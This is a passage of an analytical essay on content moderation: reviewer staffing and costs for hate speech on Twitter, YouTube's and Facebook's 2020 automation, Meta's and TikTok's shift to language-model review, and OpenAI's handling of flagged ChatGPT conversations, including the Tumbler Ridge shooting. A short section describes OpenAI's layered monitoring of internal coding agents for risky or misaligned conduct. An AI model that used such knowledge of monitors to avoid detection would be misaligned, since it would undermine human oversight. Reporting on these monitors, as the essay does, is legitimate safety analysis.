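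The same scores still ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of the total, so 100,000 tweets would contain about 290, and roughly 145 of those would be among the 3,200 with the highest scores. Software that removed all 3,200 would wrongly remove about 21 tweets for every hateful one. A reviewer who read the same 3,200 would find 145 hateful tweets, compared with about nine in a random selection of that size.

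GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model newer than the tweets, gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. It too achieved high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly because its instructions counted "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group" as hate, which seems broader than the direct attacks the annotators looked for. Stronger models have appeared since, and Meta says newer ones beat both its existing software and its reviewers in a test on celebrity impersonation.

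### The staffing formula

If software ranks the tweets and people decide what to do with them, the number of reviewers determines how far down the list they get. The simulation uses the same method as the earlier estimate for Facebook, with 100 decisions an hour per reviewer and three reviews per tweet. In an eight-hour day, a thousand reviewers can cover 1,000 × 100 × 8 ÷ 3, or about 267,000 tweets. Based on the study's totals, people posted roughly 1.3 million original tweets in German that day and 50 million in English. A thousand reviewers could therefore read about a fifth of the German tweets but only 0.5% of the English ones.

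Each additional reviewer reads lower-scoring tweets and so catches fewer hateful ones. *NaijaHate* (2024), a similar test on Nigerian Twitter, shows how quickly the returns fall. Reviewing about 1% of the country's tweets, or 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hateful ones, more than in most of the languages in *HateDay*. Reviewing 10% would catch 76%. With three reviews per tweet, catching 60% takes about 35 reviewers and catching 76% takes about 345, so the additional 310 reviewers raise the share caught by 16 percentage points.

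Tonneau and colleagues aimed to reduce exposure rather than to catch as many hateful tweets as possible. They used early engagement as a stand-in for views, which they couldn't see, and ranked tweets by

hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the ranking. A tweet with no likes, shares or replies scores zero and ranks last, as two-thirds of the hateful tweets did. Leaving those tweets unreviewed misses little of the public's exposure to hateful content, because 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement.

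The researchers took the staff size from the first report that X (formerly Twitter) filed under the DSA in 2023. They assumed that reviewers spent 31% of their time on hate speech, which was its share of manual decisions in 2024. In the simulation, this staff prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across six languages. Users were protected fairly well in English, French and German, but got almost no protection in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

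The same arithmetic explains much of this. The table combines the study's assumptions with reviewer counts by main language, which Daily Dot took from X's report. The tweet totals are rough estimates based on the study's figures.

| Language | Original tweets a day | Reviewers | Equivalent staff for hate speech | Share of tweets they could review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 million | at least 2,065 | 640 | 0.3% |
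| German | 1.3 million | 81 | 25 | 0.5% |
| French | 2.9 million | 52 | 16 | 0.15% |
| Spanish | 12 million | 20 | 6 | 0.01% |

Six people would have had to handle the hate speech in 12 million Spanish tweets a day. Even if software had ranked every hateful tweet first, they could have read only 1,600 of the roughly 39,000 hateful tweets posted each day.

### What more reviewers would cost

The researchers estimated the cost of a larger staff by multiplying the number of positions by an hourly wage and by 2,920 hours, which is eight hours on every day of the year. They assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English and adjusted it to local prices for the other languages, down to $4.53 for Arabic, based on prices in Egypt. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would cost about $66 million a year, or 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Doing so in all eight languages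 would cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of revenue.

The price depends heavily on how carefully people review:

| Reviews per tweet | Tweets per hour | Positions, all eight languages | Cost for English, share of revenue | Cost for all eight, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

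Even the cheapest version needs more people to review hate speech alone than the 2,294 X employed to enforce all its rules in 2023. Each position also has to be filled every day of the year, and someone who works 220 days covers only 60% of that, so 21,665 positions would take about 36,000 employees. Tonneau and colleagues add only 6% more staff to cover leave, which seems to overlook weekends.

Reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of the exposure to them. Most of the extra reviews would go to tweets that hardly anyone had noticed.

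These prices cover only wages, not managers, training, offices or counseling, and they depend on low pay in poorer countries. If everyone earned the American wage of $20, the 21,665 positions would cost about 25% of revenue. The estimate for English is more convincing because it doesn't depend on cheap labor abroad. Doubling it to cover overheads would still leave it below 3%.

Tonneau and colleagues call this financially feasible because it costs less than the largest fines regulators can impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The DSA's limit is 6%. The cost for all eight languages would exceed that, but no single law covers all eight. Germany's earlier law on social networks set a maximum fine of €50 million, and preventing 80% of exposure in German would cost about $21 million a year.

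However, the maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company expects to pay. A company that cared only about money would spend 1.3% of its revenue to avoid a fine of 10% of revenue only if the yearly chance of that fine was above 13%. In December 2025, the European Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for breaches of transparency rules rather than for hate speech. The German law was in force when people posted the tweets in the study, yet only 16% of the hateful German tweets were gone five months later, a share no higher than in other languages. The researchers suggest that this was because regulators had fined companies for poor reporting and procedures, not for failing to remove posts. Their figures show that Twitter could probably have afforded many more reviewers for English and German, but they don't show that the law gave it a reason to hire them.

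### Why some languages need so many more reviewers

English and German accounted for over half of the tweets in the eight languages, but they would need only about 1,600 of the 21,665 reviewer positions. The other six languages would need about 20,000, largely because the software ranks tweets in some of them so badly. If hateful tweets are scattered far down the ranked list, reviewers have to read most of it to find them. Average precision, a common measure of ranking quality, was 0.31 for French, 0.08 for Arabic and 0.02 for Turkish, where a random order would have scored about 0.005.

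Companies don't assign reviewers according to this need, or even to the number of posts. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of reviewers with the volume of posts in each language. Relative to volume, languages of the Global South got on average 55% as many reviewers as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X. X had one reviewer for Bulgarian and about as many for Italian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common, according to The Media Leader. YouTube gave most of the languages it covered more reviewers than English relative to volume, so a worldwide platform can avoid the imbalance found at X.

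In a later DSA report, X listed 69 reviewers whose main language was German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish and one for Italian. In August 2025, Meta had 635 for German, 606 for French, 3,045 for Spanish and 343 for Italian. Meta's reviewers cover two larger platforms, and its Spanish team also serves Latin America, but X's reviewers work worldwide too.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell from Meta's figures which languages need more reviewers. Meta later restored 18.5% of the German posts that its software had acted on. The figure was 24.7% for Maltese, which had one reviewer, and 6.3% for Irish, which had none. A low restoration rate may mean that the software works well, or that few people complain and nobody can judge their complaints.

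Staff numbers have fallen since the simulation's baseline. Social Media Today tracks the counts for X and TikTok:

| Company | Earlier count | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,294 (November 2023) | 1,059 (second half of 2025) | −54% |
| TikTok | 6,354 (October 2024) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | −41% |
| Meta | 7,932 (August 2025) | about 5,900 (first half of 2026) | −26% |

The companies count differently, so the changes are more informative than the totals. Most of Meta's drop came in 2026, and the figure was about 7,700 in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Instagram reaches 297 million EU users against Facebook’s 264 million* (2026). The Commission formally asked X to explain why it had cut its staff by almost 20% and was covering fewer EU languages, as EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation* reports. X continued to cut staff, and if 31% of the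 latest 1,059 work on hate speech, they can review about 88,000 posts a day under the simulation's assumptions, down from 190,000 in 2023.

### Whether money is the real limit

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their finding that Twitter removed little of it is fairly secure. The one day they sampled in September could have been unusual, but the estimate from 2020 was low too. Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in late October is a larger complication because it fell between the posting of the tweets and the check in February, but the old review team still had about a month to act. The new owner also restored suspended accounts, but these belonged to only 31 of the roughly 400,000 authors in the sample, none of whom had a hateful tweet in it. Twitter may also have removed some tweets in the ten minutes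 before the researchers' record began. But a search for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group, found five genuine threats or calls for violence that were still up after those ten minutes.

The simulation is less reliable, because it assumes that reviewers always recognize hate speech and act before a tweet spreads any further. If posts get half of their views in the first four hours, as in the earlier example of queue delay, a one-hour delay in review loses about 16% of the benefit.

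Whether reviewers recognize hateful posts could matter more. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers compared removal rates for 423 hateful tweets by how many annotators had flagged them. All three had flagged 103, two had flagged 151, and only one had flagged the other 169, whose hateful label must have come from a later check. If professional reviewers voted the same way and the majority decided, they would remove 254 of the 423, or 60%. Missing the rest, together with an hour's delay, would lower the 80% reduction in exposure to about 40%, and the 24.5% under the reported staffing to about 12%. A larger staff would still prevent over three times as much exposure as the reported one, but no number of reviewers could reach 80% without clearer rules or better training.

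The simulation also uses information that no platform has. It ranks tweets by the same early engagement that it later counts as exposure prevented, which in effect reveals each tweet's audience in advance. It also does not count wrongful removals. The people in the 21,665 positions would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, nearly all of them harmless. If their majority decisions were wrong for 1% of the harmless tweets, they would remove about 56,000 of them a day, a quarter of the number of hateful tweets posted.

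Other assumptions may overstate the number of reviewers needed. Twitter's own software may have ranked tweets better than the public tools did, and one review may be enough for obvious cases. But the results apply only to text. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each video can review six an hour instead of 100, which would multiply the cost per item by almost 17.

For English and German, the evidence supports the researchers' conclusion reasonably well, because a modest sum would have bought a much larger reduction in exposure. In Arabic and Turkish, the software is so weak that thousands of extra reviewers would mainly compensate for it. That weakness is also partly due to money. Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) classes the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb, along with Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, as languages with too little training data for accurate and fair models. *Inequalities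 and Content Moderation*, which concentrates on Africa, argues that companies neglect less profitable markets in both staff and software. To reduce exposure in Arabic, a platform could therefore hire reviewers or pay for labeled examples to improve its ranking, but the simulation doesn't show which would reduce exposure more for the same money.

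## Deciding whether software can replace the reviewers

A platform short of reviewers can also try to manage without them. Large platforms have tried this twice, first in spring 2020, when the pandemic sent reviewers home, and again since 2025, as Meta and TikTok have chosen to cut review staff and give more of the work to AI.

### The spring of 2020

In an ordinary quarter, YouTube's reviewers find that millions of videos flagged by software break no rules. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) describes the choice the company faced when it lost much of its review capacity. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up, or it could let software remove unchecked videos, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second option because it put protecting viewers first. For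 violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

The table combines removal counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and reinstatement rates from YouTube. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
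|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Creators appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. If creators who had lost a harmless video were as likely to appeal as before, wrongful removals doubled as a share of all removals and quadrupled in number. The real increase may have been larger, because YouTube stopped giving strikes (penalties against a channel) for most videos that software removed without human review, so creators had less reason to contest a mistake. Removals rose by 5.8 million, and a good part of the increase may have been videos that reviewers would have cleared in a normal quarter, but YouTube restored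 only about 163,000 videos.

These figures don't show how well the software could have done at its usual settings, because YouTube loosened the settings just as the reviewers left. In June 2020 Google also stopped counting appeals against measures other than removal, such as age restrictions, in the total. YouTube later brought reviewers back. According to YouGov, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that computers lacked people's understanding of cultural context.

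Facebook's reviewers went home in March too, and its removals rose under some rules and fell under others. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) says the company relied heavily on people to review content involving suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. With fewer reviewers, it acted on less self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram.

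Much of the steep fall on Facebook came too early to have been caused by the reviewers' absence. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* gives 5 million items for the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million for the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 for the second. Reviewers were at work for most of the first quarter, when the larger drop happened. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also records a later change to the Facebook self-injury figures.

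Instagram provides better evidence because enforcement recovered as reviewers returned. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that between the second and third quarters, removals of self-injury content rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million, and removals of child nudity and exploitation content rose from 481,000 to 1 million. Software was also improving during those months, so the reviewers' return may not account for the whole recovery.

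The number of hate speech items Facebook acted on rose instead, from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second. Rosen attributes the rise to automation that the company had just extended in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and other languages. The number was 22.1 million in the third quarter. Because Facebook had changed the software and the staff at the same time, the hate speech figures alone don't show that it did better without its reviewers.

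Facebook also lost much of its ability to measure how well its moderation was working. It couldn't always offer appeals, although users could still register disagreement and Facebook reviewed many of those cases. It also couldn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or of violent and graphic content. YouTube kept its appeals running, so outsiders can estimate how much wrongful removals increased there, but nobody can do the same for Facebook in that quarter.

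### What a language model does in a reviewer's place

In 2020, moderation software consisted mainly of matching tools and classifiers. A language model can instead take the rule as text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a setup in which the model receives an instruction, the policy and the post. The input can also include the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through a series of steps and returns a decision, its reasons and a probability that the post breaks the rule.

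This has advantages over a classifier. If the company changes a rule, it can edit the text without waiting for reviewers to label thousands of new examples. It can still set thresholds on the probability. The written reasons also give auditors more to examine than a reviewer's record of which rule applied, though those reasons may not reflect what produced the decision.

The risk of using such a model depends on how much the platform lets it decide. In early 2025, Meta began using language models to clear harmless posts from the queue, where the models' mistakes could only add missed violations. A model that makes the final decision can also remove harmless posts by mistake, and it has far more chances to do so if it judges every post on the platform instead of only those in the queue.

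### Meta's and TikTok's cuts

In May 2025 Meta wrote that language models were starting to beat human performance in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years, once the systems consistently did better than its current methods. It would rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts.

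According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's reviewers, and that Meta planned to raise the share to over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta disputes this and says it wants better quality. In Meta's tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

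Some of Meta's employees disagree. They told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company had too few ways to measure the models' performance. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts similar complaints that staff made to the Guardian in November. Some teams had lost half their people. Employees said the models had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and that it had become harder for users to get mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

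These employees can see failures that outsiders can't, but they are likely to hear about the worst cases, and some may fear for their jobs. Their accounts show that mistakes happen, but we can't tell from them how often. A count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, doesn't show how often either. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, possibly because the group became better known, and the count doesn't show that language models made those decisions.

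TikTok has made its cuts over a longer period. In 2025 it put more than 400 jobs at risk in London. In an open letter published by the TUC, campaigners said this would effectively end moderation there. In July 2026 TikTok cut its trust and safety team again, in Singapore and elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In Dublin it planned to lose about 300 workers overall, even after creating 320 new posts, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

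Software is taking over only some of this work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the two companies were moving part of it elsewhere as they laid people off in Ireland and Spain. TikTok told a committee of the British parliament that it would rely on "AI, third parties and specialist teams". Job losses in one country therefore overstate how much of the work AI has taken over.

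TikTok also told the committee that the evidence pointed to faster and more effective moderation. The members complained that it hadn't shared its data or its risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The company replied that it publishes statistics every quarter, including a proactive rate of over 99%. That rate doesn't include violating content that TikTok misses.

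The committee later asked whether TikTok had more or less misinformation than a year before. TikTok (2026) replied that it had removed about 2.8 million videos for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. The increase doesn't show whether misinformation rose or fell, because better detection would also raise removals.

Judging by more recent figures, people now seem to do much less of the removing. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok took down 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated tools. The automated share was about 87% in the last quarter of 2025. If TikTok counted removals the same way in both quarters, those that involved people fell from about 22 million to under 6 million. Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator, told Elton that people catch what the software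 lets through, including terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children. If so, the small share of removals that involve people may include some of the most harmful videos.

### What model review could improve

Speed is an advantage of software. TikTok says it removed 93% of those misinformation videos before anyone had watched them, compared with 80% a year earlier. On these figures, the number seen before removal fell from about 258,000 to 196,000, even though total removals more than doubled. The letter doesn't say how much of this improvement came from language models, but few human reviewers could act before the first view.

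Model review could also help people whose languages have few reviewers or none. Meta says that its earlier coverage was about 80 languages, that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that it can add capacity in any of those languages as needed. Meta listed no Irish-language reviewers in 2025, so even a mediocre model might be an improvement for Irish speakers. But a model that covers a language may still make many mistakes in it, and Meta's staff say the models do worse outside English.

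Given the evidence of trauma among reviewers, a model only as accurate as they are would still be worth using on graphic material. Meta lists repetitive review of such material among the tasks it wants to hand over to software.

Some of Meta's early results also go beyond what its reviewers could do. Meta says the new systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no existing review team had caught. They also detected an account takeover from the combination of a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, none of which would look suspicious alone.

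The largest potential gain from using software is that it could examine every item. Facebook and Instagram users produce about 2.2 billion items a day, and people can review under 0.5% of them. Suppose that 0.3% of these items break a rule and that a model catches 90% of the violations while wrongly flagging one harmless item in 1,000. The model would flag about 6 million violations and 2 million harmless items a day. The roughly 12,500 reviewers Meta listed in August 2025 could have checked all 8 million at the pace assumed earlier.

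That false-alarm rate may be optimistic, since GPT-5.1 reached high recall on hateful tweets only with very low precision. Cost is also an obstacle. Pinterest's model labels an item for about 5% of what a person costs, and at that price, examining 2.2 billion items a day would cost about 11 times as much as having people check 10 million. A cheaper classifier could first select the items for the model to examine. Still, the example suggests that better models would make reviewers more useful, because each would waste less time on harmless posts. Meta is instead using the models to employ fewer reviewers.

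### Testing the 13%

Meta's average gain is modest. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, roughly the rate Zuckerberg admitted in 2018, models that make 13% fewer mistakes are wrong in 8.7%.

Results also differ widely between rules, which the average doesn't show. In March, Meta said that its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If that category accounted for a tenth of reviewers' mistakes, a 13% fall overall would mean that mistakes in the other categories fell by only about 8%. If it accounted for a fifth, mistakes elsewhere would hardly have fallen, and under some rules they would probably have increased. The two results come from different tests, so this is only a rough check.

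The same thing can happen with languages. In this invented example, the models make 13% fewer mistakes overall but over 50% more in every language except English.

| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800,000 | 80,000 (10%) | 56,000 (7%) |
| Other languages | 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 31,000 (15.5%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

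Meta's claim and its employees' complaints could therefore both be true.

It also matters whether the people and the models judged the same posts. If Meta sends models the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to reviewers, the models will make fewer mistakes even if they have worse judgment. It is also unclear from the published figures which model was tested. By June, Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. In November it gave the same two figures, 13% and 10%, as the result of its "latest tests". The later tests may have produced identical results, or Meta may have been repeating old ones.

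Meta's published figure for overall precision was slightly higher in mid-2026 than in late 2025, even though models had taken over about half of the review requests by then. A general collapse in precision is therefore unlikely, but spam dominates the overall figure, so it could hide a large fall for hate speech.

### Who supplies the right answers

To count mistakes, a company needs an answer key, and the people who write the key make mistakes too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows how much the choice of key can matter. The researchers labeled posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X, according to Bluesky's policy and compared their labels with those of its moderation service. Of the posts that Bluesky had labeled, they judged only 83.7% unsafe. They also judged 34.6% unsafe in a group they call near-moderated posts, none of which Bluesky had labeled.

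If a model that agreed with the researchers about every post were graded against Bluesky's decisions, it would be marked wrong on 16% of the moderated posts and 35% of the near-moderated ones. A model that copied every Bluesky decision, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score. The researchers' labels are also open to dispute, though the annotators agreed well with each other, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

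Meta trained its models partly on past decisions by people who handled appeals, according to heise. Those decisions include mistakes like the one about the Argentine poem, whose author was reclaiming slurs. If similar reviewers decided the correct answers for Meta's test, it would count some inherited mistakes as correct. Independent experts who had more time and could see the whole post would decide more accurately. Meta has not published enough about its tests to show whether it used such experts or reviewers like those who handled appeals.

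Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for newer systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses of three slurs. For the three slurs combined, the models' agreement with human annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance level. General-purpose models were no more consistently accurate than those built for moderation. Some of the disagreement may come from posts that people would also disagree about, but with agreement this low, a model is of little use for deciding whether a gay writer's joke is an attack on gay people.

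### The same mistake many times

A reviewer who misunderstands a phrase may get a few dozen posts wrong before a colleague or an auditor notices. A model that misclassifies the phrase can make the same mistake on every post that contains it, in the same hour. Software with the same error rate as human reviewers can therefore cause quite different harm, because its mistakes may silence most of the people who discuss a particular war instead of being spread across all users.

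Repeated mistakes also make appeals less useful. In a hypothetical case with a million harmless posts, every author whose post is removed appeals. Reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and the models 8.7% of the time.

| First decision | Appeal | Wrongly removed at first | Still down after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Another reviewer, with independent mistakes | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Model | Same model, with the same mistakes | 87,000 | 87,000 |
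| Model | Reviewer, with independent mistakes | 87,000 | 8,700 |

The model is better than people at the first decision, but using it for the appeal as well leaves almost nine times as many harmless posts down as using people for both. The example somewhat overstates the advantage of human review, because reviewers share misunderstandings too and most users never appeal. It is still a strong reason to keep people on appeals. Meta has promised human review only for appeals against the loss of an account, which are a small share of all appeals.

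A second model may not be an independent check on the first. In *Policy Over Purpose*, general-purpose and moderation models alike did best with one slur and worst with another. The models might still disagree on individual posts, but they seem to make more mistakes on the same kinds of post, probably because they were trained on similar text.

One advantage of consistent mistakes is that a company can correct them all together. Once Meta knows that a model misreads a phrase, it can change the instructions, run the model again on past removals and restore thousands of posts. It would have to find human reviewers' mistakes one at a time. But somebody has to spot the pattern first, and a run of successful appeals may not be enough, as in the case of the Colombian cartoon.

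Shared mistakes do the most damage when a company also uses models to measure what it has missed. Suppose 1,000 out of every million views would be of violations if the platform did nothing. A model recognizes 80% of the violating posts, and the platform removes them before anyone sees them, so 200 violating views remain. An independent labeler who also recognizes 80% of violations would find 160 of the 200, and the standard correction for missed cases would bring the estimate back to 200. If the platform labeled its sample with the model that made the removals, it would find none, because the remaining 200 are all views of posts that this model doesn't recognize. The correction can't help, since it only works if the labeler recognizes the remaining violations as reliably as violations in general.

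Two different models trained on the same past decisions would probably share some mistakes. Meta now uses AI to help measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, and it says that experts will evaluate its systems. The more of the sampled views those experts label without seeing the model's answer, the more its prevalence figures can be trusted. Meta will also need new human decisions for training. If people handle only a tenth of some kinds of content, they will label far fewer examples of new slang and scams, and a model trained on earlier models' decisions will repeat their mistakes.

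### Figures that would settle it

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits but urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They worried about bias, invented facts, sarcasm and coded language, and about whether safeguards could keep up with a sudden crisis. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) announces a study that will draw on confidential access to Meta's system. The Board was still asking the public how to audit language models and how they compare with classifiers and reviewers, although models had by then been handling half of Meta's review requests for months.

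The most useful evidence would be a blind test. Reviewers and models would judge the same random sample of queued posts, and outside experts who saw neither answer would decide the correct one. Meta would publish the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 8.7%, the test would need about 7,900 posts for each combination of language and rule. Covering ten rules in the EU's 24 official languages would take 1.9 million posts. If three experts judged each post at half the usual pace, the work would occupy about 65 people for a year, far fewer than the reviewers whose jobs Meta has cut.

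To cover posts that never reach the queue, Meta and TikTok would also have to publish prevalence for each major language, based on samples labeled by people. For appeals, they should report how often people reversed decisions by models and by other people, and what share of each kind of decision users contested. Even a single quarter's data can reveal a lot, as YouTube's figures from 2020 show.

Comparing the periods before and after a cut would still have the problem that spoiled Facebook's figures in 2020, because the news, the rules and the software also change between the two periods. A platform could avoid this by withdrawing reviewers from some queues or languages before others, in random order, and measuring all of them by the same method throughout. If wrongful removals or prevalence rose only where reviewers had been withdrawn, the company would know that the withdrawal was the cause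 and could bring them back before extending the cut everywhere.

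## Applying the procedure to the outputs of AI services

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, handles suspicious conversations in much the same order as Meta handles suspicious posts. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps. Classifiers, language models, hash matching and blocklists screen what users write and do. When these tools flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behavior. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation, which the company reserves for a small number of cases. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Users can appeal a ban.

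The penalties also resemble those on social media. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and may permanently lose their accounts if they keep trying. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

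OpenAI has a similar system for the AI agents that write code inside the company. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a language model that examined each agent's actions and reasoning after the session ended, then sent suspicious cases to people. The model screened tens of millions of sessions in five months, and about 1,000 reached a person. That is at most one session in 20,000, or about seven a day. A small team could spend an hour on each case, so the software's thresholds probably limited human review more than staffing did.

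According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers by October 2026. The first is a set of probes that read signals inside the model as it works. The next three are a language model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, after which people respond.

### Monitored or read by a person

A company can truthfully say that it monitors every conversation while its staff read almost none of them. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions both automated systems and human review but gives no figures for either. OpenAI's 2026 account of its procedure implies that a person assesses every flagged conversation. It doesn't give the number of flags, so there could be a few hundred reviews a day or many thousands.

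OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that a "small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If that is right, reviewers reach some flagged conversations too late to help anyone.

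The word "review" causes confusion as well. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI writes that AIs review millions of conversations for signs that its models behaved badly. This doesn't mean that a person saw any of those conversations.

People also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to help improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors reportedly do this work (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Because different teams choose what to read for different purposes, a stranger may read a harmless question about a rash while a threatening conversation stays unread.

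### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and the account went to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but took no further action.

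On February 10, 2026, the user killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an education assistant at a school. Twenty-seven people were injured. The police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister. In June 2025 the reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the company required for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became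 public. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed it.

More reviewers would not have changed the first decision, because the software had flagged the right account and people had read it. The disagreement was about where to set the threshold for telling the police. By the same formula as for removing posts, a referral is worth making when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *R*, where *p* is the chance that the user will attack someone, *M* is the harm a referral could prevent, and *R* is the harm of a needless police visit. If one in 1,000 users who write such things goes on to attack people, OpenAI should refer them all only if *M* is more than 999 times *R*. Many people would say it is for a school shooting, provided that the police could prevent it. But the police would get 999 false leads for each real one, on top of the other cases waiting for them.

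The courts will now consider the same question. According to a column by a South Korean lawyer, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and students and school staff filed another 30 in September. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safety team had recommended telling the police. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to warn the police. The province wants compensation for public costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations. Nobody has yet proved how specific the user's messages were or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

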